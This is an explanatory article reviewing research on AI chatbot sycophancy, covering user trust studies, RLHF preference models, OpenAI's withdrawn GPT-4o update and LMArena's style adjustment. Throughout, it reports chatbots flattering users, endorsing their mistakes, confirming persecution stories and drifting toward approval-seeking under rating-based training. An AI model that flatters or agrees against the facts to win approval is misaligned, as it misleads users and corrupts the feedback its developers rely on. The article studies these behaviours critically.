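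But the baseline was already sycophantic. It validated users in 78% of the social test cases, and in a survey of opinions about language research it agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from a model that ignored the user's view. The objective persona scored 55%, the closest of the four to neutral. The flattery already in the baseline may have raised its ratings, with more flattery having no further effect. If so, the objective persona was rated lower partly because it flattered people less.

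Ratings also had little room to rise, because the baseline's satisfaction rating was already 4.41 out of 5. With about 50 people for each persona, the study could easily have missed an increase of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

In the live chats, too, the sycophantic model was typical and the critical one unusual, at least in how often they endorsed users' actions. Cheng and colleagues checked that the sycophantic model did so about as often as leading commercial systems. Both studies therefore show that people rate an assistant lower when it is more critical than the chatbots they are used to, but not that a company would get higher ratings by making its chatbot more flattering than it already is.

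The political experiments are better suited to this question because they included an ordinary chatbot as well as a control group. The sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme, and the disagreeable one made them less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions didn't significantly increase extremity, so the extra sycophancy may have had some effect in that setting. But those findings are about what people believed. The main result about what they liked compares the sycophantic chatbots with the disagreeable ones, so it combines any increase in liking from sycophancy with any decrease from disagreement.

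### Why disagreement might cost more trust

A penalty for disagreement doesn't have to come from hurt feelings. Suppose a user is 80% sure they were in the right. They think the AI is equally likely to be a capable adviser, which reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, or a useless one, which in effect tosses a coin. A capable adviser would agree with them with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

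and a useless one with probability 0.5. After hearing the verdict, the user should conclude that

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{0.74}{0.74 + 0.50} \approx 0.60, \qquad P(\text{capable} \mid \text{disagrees}) = \frac{0.26}{0.26 + 0.50} \approx 0.34$$

Agreement raises trust by 10 percentage points and disagreement lowers it by 16. Disagreement has the larger effect because the user expected a good adviser to agree, so disagreement is more surprising. This can happen without the user enjoying agreement or resenting disagreement. The same reasoning could explain why people thought the disagreeable political chatbots were biased, since an AI that keeps arguing against a view seems wrong to someone confident in that view.

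But this reasoning is reliable only if the AI's verdict depends on the facts. Participants in these experiments didn't know that researchers had fixed the AI's attitude in advance, and people who use a commercial chatbot may not realise how readily it agrees with everyone.

The two explanations predict different results for unsure users. If a user thinks they are equally likely to be right or wrong, they should expect a capable adviser to agree with them half the time, the same as one guessing at random. Agreement and disagreement are then no evidence of how capable the AI is, so trust shouldn't change. If feelings are responsible, an unsure user should still trust the supportive AI more, perhaps especially so because they need more reassurance. Rathje and colleagues and Naveed and Fain both asked participants before the conversation how sure they were, so comparing the trust gap among confident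 participants with the gap among unsure ones would be a useful first test.

A new experiment could go further by asking people factual questions and recording their answers before the assistant replies. The assistant would agree, disagree or give relevant information without a verdict, in either a warm or a blunt tone, and it would be right half the time in every condition. Participants would rate how much they enjoyed each reply and how likely it was to be correct. If people simply like agreement, they should enjoy it more without overestimating its accuracy. If feelings distort judgement, people should rate wrong answers as more likely to be correct when the assistant agrees warmly than when it agrees bluntly, even if they were equally sure of their own answers beforehand.

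## Do users notice flattery, and does noticing lower trust?

People easily spot flattery when a chatbot aims it at someone else, but they seem to be worse at spotting it in their own conversations. When they do notice it, some trust the chatbot less, while others still enjoy the flattery. The experiments on trust appear to contradict one another, partly because some used obvious flattery and others used agreement that most people overlooked.

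### Being flattered and watching someone else be flattered

People often have more reason than a bystander to believe a compliment they receive, because they already agree with it. If you think your business plan is good, a chatbot that calls it excellent will seem right to you. A stranger reading the exchange can more easily wonder whether the chatbot praises every plan.

Rehani and colleagues cite a 2010 marketing study by Chan and Sengupta as evidence that flattery can make a good impression even when it is clearly insincere. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, cite earlier research in which people responded to compliments from a computer much as they do to compliments from a person.

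To develop their Social Sycophancy Scale, Rehani and colleagues asked people to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and then rate the chatbot. In Study 1, 291 people read conversations about stress and rated 30 statements. The chatbots rarely disagreed with users, so the statements about disagreement were of little use. The researchers dropped statements about whether the chatbot seemed sincere and natural, because these didn't fit consistently with the rest. A chatbot can apparently seem sycophantic to readers without seeming fake.

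Studies 2 and 3, with 291 and 295 people, used conversations about moral and personal matters. The chatbot had instructions either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Readers rated it from 1 to 5 on eight statements, which cover three qualities:

- *Uncritical agreement* means supporting the user's viewpoint without disagreeing or questioning assumptions.
- *Obsequiousness* means flattering excessively, seeming eager to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
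- *Excitement* means seeming enthusiastic about the conversation.

In Study 2, readers gave the flattering chatbot an average sycophancy score of 4.09 and the challenging one 2.70, a gap of 2.32 standard deviations. In Study 3, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92, a gap of 1.57 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the flattering chatbot would give a higher sycophancy score than a randomly chosen reader of the challenging one about 95% of the time in Study 2 and 87% in Study 3.

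This was a fairly easy test, because one chatbot was instructed to flatter, the other was instructed to object, and the questionnaire asked directly about flattery. Readers could recognise flattery when asked about it, but they might not have mentioned it otherwise.

### What observers hold against a flatterer

The same readers rated how far they trusted the chatbot, how good its information was and how enjoyable it would be to talk to. This table shows how those ratings correlated with the sycophancy scores, with Study 2 before Study 3 in each cell:

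| Sycophancy score | Trust | Quality of information | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | −.08, −.11 | −.11, −.11 | −.03, −.04 |
| Uncritical agreement | −.01, .02 | −.08, .00 | −.03, .01 |
| Obsequiousness | −.26, −.34 | −.27, −.33 | −.19, −.23 |
| Excitement | .24, .25 | .26, .26 | .33, .31 |

The overall sycophancy score depended heavily on which chatbot a reader saw but was almost unrelated to trust. Readers who could plainly see that their chatbot was sycophantic trusted it nearly as much as other readers trusted the other chatbot. Trust was lower only when the chatbot seemed to grovel, and higher when it seemed keen.

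The wording may explain some of this. "Showed excessive flattery" is a complaint, so a reader who disliked the chatbot for any reason would be more inclined to agree with it, whereas calling someone enthusiastic is usually praise.

The near-zero correlation between agreement and trust may also hide two opposite tendencies. Chatbots that seemed to agree more also seemed more obsequious (the two scores correlated at .61 in Study 2 and .49 in Study 3), and obsequiousness went with lower trust. A partial correlation estimates how agreement relates to trust among readers who saw the same amount of obsequiousness:

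$$r_{AT \cdot O} = \frac{r_{AT} - r_{AO}\, r_{OT}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AO}^2)(1 - r_{OT}^2)}}$$

Here $A$ is agreement, $T$ is trust and $O$ is obsequiousness. The published figures give about .19 for Study 2 and .23 for Study 3. With obsequiousness held constant, agreement went with somewhat higher trust, which suggests that observers object to fawning more than to agreement. These are correlations, and readers who trusted a chatbot may have rated it more favourably on everything.

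All these people were reading someone else's chat. Rehani and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to notice sycophancy directed at themselves, because agreement seems appropriate when they think they are being reasonable.

### Choosing among three assistants

In one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, users received flattery themselves and could compare it with other responses. Each of 500 people discussed a personal situation with three assistants, labelled only as Models A, B and C. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one questioned them. All three had the same instructions about tone, and each conversation lasted three turns.

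When asked which assistant they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%, but it doesn't show which received more.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging assistant to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave the most useful advice as their reason for choosing an assistant.

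Trying the alternatives didn't put most people off the sycophantic assistant. But they said they liked it because it made them feel understood, which suggests they weren't confusing that feeling with the quality of its advice.

Users may be able to make this distinction even without a comparison. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people each talked to just one assistant, either sycophantic or neutral. Users of the sycophantic assistant reported more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but they didn't rate it significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). They also felt more confident and clearer about what to do next (d = 0.39), which could matter if their plan was bad.

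The choice study is a limited test of whether comparison helps. People gave reasons only for their own choice, so it doesn't show whether those who picked the sycophantic assistant also thought the challenging one was more objective. Asking everyone to rate all three assistants for usefulness and objectivity would show that. People can also be wrong about their reasons, as the students who watched the warm or cold lecturer were. And because personal situations rarely have a correct answer, comparing the assistants was unlikely to reveal a mistake.

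Three turns is also very little time for flattery to become tiresome. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal topics with one assistant in 12 sessions over three weeks. Many of the topics involved something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so the assistant often had good reason to object. Users' ratings of how much their assistant validated and challenged them matched its intended behaviour, so people with the sycophantic assistant could tell, at least on average, that it was affirming them. They still found it more helpful than users of the neutral assistant found theirs, and felt more understood by it as the weeks went by.

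### Novices who thought they were on the right track

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with some knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs. Each program trained a model to make a prediction, such as whether someone had a high income, and contained four deliberate errors. The students worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each program.

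The researchers then tested the repaired models on new data and scored them on a scale where 0% meant no better than the faulty version and 100% meant as good as a version with every planted error fixed. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both about equally often. But the sycophantic chatbot confirmed the mistakes, so students spent more of their time following bad advice.

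Despite this, they didn't rate either chatbot significantly higher for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. They had some sense of the difference, as they gave the corrective chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternatives and believed their model had improved more with it. With only 24 students, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in how reliable the chatbots seemed.

In interviews afterwards, seven of the 24 students (29%, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 15% to 49%) described a difference related to sycophancy. Five had noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 had noticed nothing. Some students recalled differences only when the interviewer pressed them, so the 29% may depend on how persistent the interviewer was.

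The sycophantic chatbot was hard to detect because it mainly agreed with people, without adding extra praise. In Bo and colleagues' example of the experiment, even the corrective chatbot says "Great idea" before it disagrees. Students could therefore tell little from the tone, and would have needed to know the subject to see that the agreement was wrong. One student said that it's easy to spot wrong information in a field you know well, but that they couldn't really tell here.

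Correcting users could also lower their trust. One student was sure that a model wasn't overfitting, which means matching its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The model was overfitting, and the corrective chatbot said so, but the student remained unconvinced, ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as less reliable because of it.

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbots may differ from each other more than real products do. They also encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to agree with. Someone who only asks what is wrong with a program would give it fewer.

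### Obvious flattery and faint flattery

In an earlier experiment, *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) tested much less subtle flattery. Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, participants gave their own answer, could consult a chatbot and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for one question and could ignore it for the other two. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and the others used a version told to be "excessively agreeable" and never to contradict the user.

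Of the 50 people who used ordinary ChatGPT, 47 followed it on all three questions, compared with only 29 of the 50 who used the flattering chatbot. Even that lower figure probably overstates their trust. If someone guessed that Napoleon died in March and the flattering chatbot agreed, keeping that answer would count as following the chatbot, even if they had ignored it.

Participants' comments support this reading. Carro told only half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among flattered users who were never told the answers, 16 followed the chatbot throughout, but 15 of those 16 said its responses weren't reliable or accurate. Twelve blamed its habit of agreeing with them. They seem to have mostly stuck to their own guesses.

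Carro showed some flattered users the correct answers to separate distrust of flattery from distrust of mistakes. Self-reported trust fell significantly among those who learned the answers (p = .0016) but showed no significant change among those who didn't (p = .26). Carro concludes that trust fell whether or not people could check the chatbot, but these tests give clear evidence of a fall only among users who were shown its mistakes. Users' comments do suggest that people can recognise a chatbot as flattering and unreliable without seeing the correct answers. With about 25 people in each group, the questionnaire could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

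The flattery was also extreme. Carro rejected 70 participants, some for not following instructions and others because the chatbot had slipped into telling them the truth, so the remaining flattered users saw it at its most sycophantic. Many of them distrusted that chatbot in particular, not language models in general. When asked whether they would use language models again, 38% said they would under different conditions, for example with standard ChatGPT.

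Carro notes that such an exaggerated flatterer makes it difficult to tell whether people disliked its tone or its agreement. Sun and Wang varied the two separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o that either took the user's side or kept giving both sides, and that either paid compliments or kept to a neutral, professional style. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale, based on statements such as whether it was pretending in order to please its users:

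| | Took the user's side | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Taking the user's side made the neutral assistant seem more authentic and the complimentary one less so. The two effects differ by

$$(3.55 - 4.03) - (4.09 - 3.71) = -0.86$$

points (p = .033). Sun and Wang had suggested beforehand that people may accept one friendly signal as natural but start to suspect a strategy when several come together. The pattern resembles Cheng and colleagues' result for moral trust, which agreement seemed to raise only when the reply sounded neutral.

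The evidence that perceived authenticity affected trust is weaker. It comes from a mediation analysis, a statistical model which assumes that the assistant's behaviour changes how authentic it seems, and that this changes trust. The estimated indirect effect on trust in the assistant's competence was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.01. But participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so some may have called the assistant fake because they already distrusted it.

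However, users felt less irritated and resistant when the assistant took their side, and compliments made it seem more like human company. In the same kind of analysis, both effects raised trust in its competence. Users can therefore find a flattering assistant less genuine and still trust it more overall, if it is pleasant enough to deal with.

Participants also rated the two assistants similarly for qualities such as warmth and praise, giving the complimentary one 4.97 out of 7 and the neutral one 4.81. Either the neutral assistant was already quite friendly or people barely noticed the extra praise. The experiment can't show how they would react to heavier flattery.

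### Users who resent flattery and users who want it

These experiments mostly involved chatbots that participants had never used and had no reason to care about. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) examined what people write about chatbots they choose to use. They searched a ChatGPT forum on Reddit for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, all from the second half of 2025.

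Users described several ways of detecting flattery. Some learned to recognise stock openings such as "Perfect" and "Fantastic". One tested ChatGPT by proposing weak business ideas, which it supported. Others gave the same request to another chatbot, such as Claude or Gemini, or noticed that ChatGPT changed its answer when they changed how they asked.

Noticing flattery led some users to stop trusting ChatGPT's judgement. One complained that it said they were right whenever they pushed back, although they knew they weren't always right. Another had relied on its encouragement to develop a project, then lost all motivation when they realised the confidence had come from flattery.

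Others kept using ChatGPT but changed what they trusted it for. They skipped the compliments and read the rest, or set it to challenge their reasoning. One user stopped hinting at the answer they expected. Instead of asking whether a banana had made them ill, for example, they would ask about the benefits and drawbacks of eating bananas. This seems a sensible way to use a chatbot that agrees too readily, since its agreement is weak evidence that the user is right, but it may still have useful information.

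Other users valued the validation. A mental health practitioner praised how GPT-4o gave people credit for seeking support. Another user defended a divorcing woman who had found ChatGPT's uncritical support helpful, arguing that it was exactly what she needed. People who come to a chatbot for comfort may not be very disappointed to discover that it is supportive by habit.

The researchers estimated that 9.46% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy, 9.96% expressed positive ones, and 1.29% mentioned a loss of trust. These figures are very rough because a program produced them by counting words. The figures also can't be used to estimate how many users notice flattery, because the researchers searched for people who were already talking about it. Users may have learned what to look for from the publicity after OpenAI withdrew an overly sycophantic update to GPT-4o in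 April 2025.

### Why the results on trust conflict

The experiments differ in how visible the flattery was, what people were trying to do and whether they could find out that the chatbot was wrong:

| Study | Visibility | Task | Could mistakes come to light? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehani and colleagues | Strong, in someone else's chat | Reading moral and personal conversations | No clear right answers | Trust lower with obsequiousness, higher with excitement |
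| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirmation in an ordinary tone | Discussing one's own situation | No clear right answers | Most people chose the sycophantic assistant |
| Bo and colleagues | Agreement with little extra praise | Repairing a program | Only through the model's scores | No clear difference in rated reliability |
| Carro | Extreme | Answering factual questions | Yes, for half the users | Trust clearly fell when answers were revealed |
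| Sun and Wang | Faint compliments | Discussing an opinion | No clear right answers | Compliments plus agreement seemed less authentic |

Visibility alone could explain a good deal. Suppose a share $n$ of users notice the flattery and lower their trust by $L$ points, while the rest raise theirs by $G$ points. The average change in trust is

$$\Delta T = (1-n)G - nL$$

As an invented example, suppose flattery raises trust by half a point among users who don't notice it ($G$) and lowers it by one point among those who do ($L$). If 80% of users notice, as they might with a flatterer like Carro's, average trust falls by 0.7 points. If 29% notice, as in the program-repair study, it rises by about 0.06 points, which a small experiment would not detect. Researchers who report only the average would then miss that every user's trust had changed, up for some and down for others, so they should also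 ask users what they noticed and compare the two groups.

The visibility of the flattery can't be the whole explanation, because readers in Rehani and colleagues' studies saw the sycophancy clearly and trusted the chatbot hardly any less overall. They were judging moral and personal conversations, where wanting a supportive reply may be reasonable. People in Carro's experiment wanted to know a fact, and a chatbot that repeats their own guess is useless for that. The studies differ in many other ways, including whether people judged their own conversation or someone else's, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would give the same people the same flattering assistant for both kinds of task.

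Users also have to learn of mistakes in a way that lets them trace the mistakes to flattery. Carro's participants saw the correct answer next to what the chatbot had told them. The students repairing programs could see their model's scores, and some knew they had done badly, but a poor score has many possible causes. One student who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot thought this was because they had asked it uninformed questions.

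## User approval as a signal for training and ranking

Developers use users' ratings to train and rank models, so those ratings can affect other people's conversations as well as the users' own. If people rate chatbots higher when the chatbots agree with them, training on those ratings can make a chatbot agree more, even if its developers don't intend it.

### How ratings change a model

In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a separate program, called a *preference model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score $s$, which developers typically fit so that

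$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Finally, the chatbot writes many new answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People never see most of these answers, so they can't correct the scores.

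The preference model learns anything that helps predict people's choices, whether or not it relates to accuracy. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over an equally pleasant wrong one 70% of the time, and choose an answer with a compliment over the same answer without one 60% of the time. To match these choices, the model must give about 0.85 points for being correct and 0.41 for a compliment. A wrong answer with one compliment still scores lower than a correct answer with none. But if the points add up, a wrong answer with three compliments gets 1.22 and scores higher. When the chatbot can't produce a correct answer, it can raise its score only by adding compliments.

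If raters overlook more mistakes in assertive answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, training on their ratings will also favour assertiveness.

### Agreement in early training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this problem in data that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot, Claude. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or empathetic. They then used the features to predict which answer people had preferred.

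Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won a comparison, though not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to win, other things being equal. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreeing with the user could raise a 50% chance to about 56% at most. This advantage is small in any one comparison, but training applies it to every answer the chatbot writes.

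The researchers also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception, and the preference model scored a reply that agreed persuasively and a reply that corrected the user. When the correction gave no explanation, the agreeing reply scored higher 95% of the time. That comparison favored the agreeing reply, which was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher. Even then, the agreeing reply came out ahead 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

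Crowdworkers who compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions, so they had no reason to enjoy the agreement. When they chose wrong answers, it was probably because they found them persuasive and couldn't look anything up. If so, asking raters to ignore flattery wouldn't solve the problem, since they would still need to know which reply was true.

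Using this preference model had mixed effects. In *best-of-N sampling*, a chatbot writes N answers and the preference model picks one. Choosing from up to 32 answers made the chosen answer less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to bias its feedback towards the user's opinion. It was already sycophantic before that stage, so ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy.

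The preference model also chose less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a short exchange to the start of each conversation in which the user asked for the truth. The model had apparently learned more about truthfulness than its ordinary scores reflected.

More recent work suggests that people reward agreement only in some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences, including votes from LMArena, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. People who reward agreement in those cases are partly rewarding accuracy, and a preference model could learn to do the same if it can detect when the user is right.

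### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and was withdrawing it by the following Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become overly supportive but disingenuous. In a longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

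OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

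An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.6 points higher than a flattering one on the existing signals, and two separate changes each add 0.4 points to the flattering reply. With either change alone, the candid reply still leads by 0.2 points, so a developer who tests each change separately would find nothing wrong. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, and training begins to reinforce flattery.

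OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, but called this an early assessment. Neither post reports what happened to a version trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

Before release, OpenAI had tested the update with *offline evaluations*, which run a model on prepared questions without real users. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. A small number of ChatGPT users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, which it had also used in training the update. If users gave flattering replies a thumbs-up, sycophancy would have counted as an improvement in the trial.

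Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The testers and the users in the trial were both reacting partly to how the model felt to them, but the testers' reaction was the better warning. The testers had experience designing models and knew the company's published rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. A user who receives one encouraging reply has much less to compare it with. This is a single case, though, and testers who dislike a harmless change of tone could also delay a good update.

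After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to consider letting volunteers try some models early. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This weighting could help if users come to resent flattery, but people in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study felt more understood by a sycophantic assistant over time.

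### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

Anthropic has compared thumbs ratings with the content of conversations on a much larger scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

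Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, the potential to distort reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI model classified these conversations, so nobody read them directly.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened:

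| Sign in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| User adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User's value judgement was not their own | Well below average |
| User acted against their values | Well below average |

The last two signs often included expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Unsurprisingly, people who expressed regret gave lower ratings. Those who had adopted a false belief may not have known anything was wrong.

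These ratings don't prove that users liked being misled. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and each rating covers the whole conversation, so someone may have approved of the useful parts. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But the pattern held across subjects, so it probably isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

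A preference model doesn't necessarily reproduce this pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations that invited disempowering replies, and had one of Anthropic's standard preference models choose among up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies didn't substantially change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset some of users' attraction to disempowering replies.

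### What happens when developers train for warmth

Developers can also make a chatbot more pleasant without using ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer.

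The researchers tested both versions of each model on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm versions made more errors on all four, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for harder cases. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the work, reports that one warm model, when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, treated the myth as a fascinating possibility.

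The increase depended on what else the user wrote:

| Message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question from a user who expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| Question from a user who expressed admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question with the user's own wrong answer | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong answer and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

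Neither anger nor happiness alone made a significant difference to the gap. The effect of sadness is worrying because upset people may have less energy to check an answer and may especially welcome a warm one.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but allowing for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the models hadn't generally become less capable. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these versions ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below, which suggests that the warm style, rather than retraining itself, caused most of the increase in errors.

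The earlier experiments on presentation tried to change an answer's tone while keeping its claims the same. Here, the researchers changed the tone of the training examples, and the models' claims changed too. The researchers suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models may learn from human writing that warmth and agreement go together. Raters in earlier rounds of training may also have rewarded warmth over correctness.

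A user who chose between the two versions of these models by how friendly they seemed would usually have ended up with the less accurate one. This may not be true of commercial chatbots, whose developers can use more elaborate training and reward accuracy as well as warmth. Instructing the models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

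User approval also determines how models rank publicly. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena or Arena, turns its visitors' votes into a ranking with a formula much like the one used for preference models. The formula gives each model a strength $\beta$, and the stronger of two models is more likely to win a vote when the difference in strength is larger. But a model may win votes because it writes longer or more heavily formatted answers.

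To separate the two, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style. The analysis first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS being the group behind the ranking. With a single style feature, the formula is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big((\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma z\big)$$

Here $z$ is the difference in style between the two answers and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters seem to give it. For length, $z$ is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so a gap of 20 words counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Fitting the formula to the whole set of votes estimates all the strengths and $\gamma$ together.

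Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, so the total inside the brackets is about 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that, the remaining difference in strength is 0.16, and A should win only 54% of votes between answers of equal length.

Li and colleagues adjusted model rankings for answer length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

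A later version, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025), covered feelings more directly by counting emojis and using a language model to classify the tone of each chatbot's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 dropped in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued tone, rose. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes LMArena's statement that Meta had customised that version of Llama 4 "to optimize for human preference".

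However, users preferred very negative replies to neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. Adjusting for tone in those cases would discount part of what made the reply good.

The adjustment can also remove credit for substance. Suppose a model writes at length when it has worked out a full solution and briefly when it hasn't. Its long answers will win more votes because they are better, but the formula may attribute some of those wins to length. Li and colleagues give a similar example, in which step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. They say that measuring the effect of length itself would require randomised trials.

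The formula also can't adjust for anything it doesn't measure, so a confident tone or agreement with the user's opinion will still raise a model's strength unless someone adds a feature for it. The adjustment doesn't check accuracy either. If the wrong answer about cake pans wasn't longer, more heavily formatted or more cheerful than the correct one, the formula would credit the vote to the strength of the model that wrote it.

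### Why developers still use approval

One argument for using approval as a signal is that most of it seems to reflect real merit. In a draft paper based on LMArena data, Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates how much users have gained from newer models. He attributes 61% of the average user's gain, and 71% of the gain in coding, to improvements in the models' intelligence. The rest isn't necessarily bias if clarity and warmth are part of quality.

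Ratings can also reveal faults that developers didn't think to test for. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI still described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped convince the company to withdraw the update within days.

More ratings make the majority's choice more reliable only if raters are right more often than not. Suppose five people independently judge which of two answers is correct, and the majority decides. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, because the wrong answer is more persuasive, the majority is right 41% of the time. Extra ratings cancel out individual slips but reinforce mistakes that most people make. Approval is therefore a better signal for a recipe that people have cooked than for a medical claim they can't check.

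Developers can also rely less on approval. Claude 2's preference model already used human judgements only for helpfulness, while an AI model judged whether answers were harmful. By 2026, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues, developers often also trained on examples that AI models had generated from written rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Human feedback remained central. LMArena has added a category for expert-level problems drawn from real work, where voters may be more likely to notice a wrong answer.

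## What a sycophancy evaluation should measure

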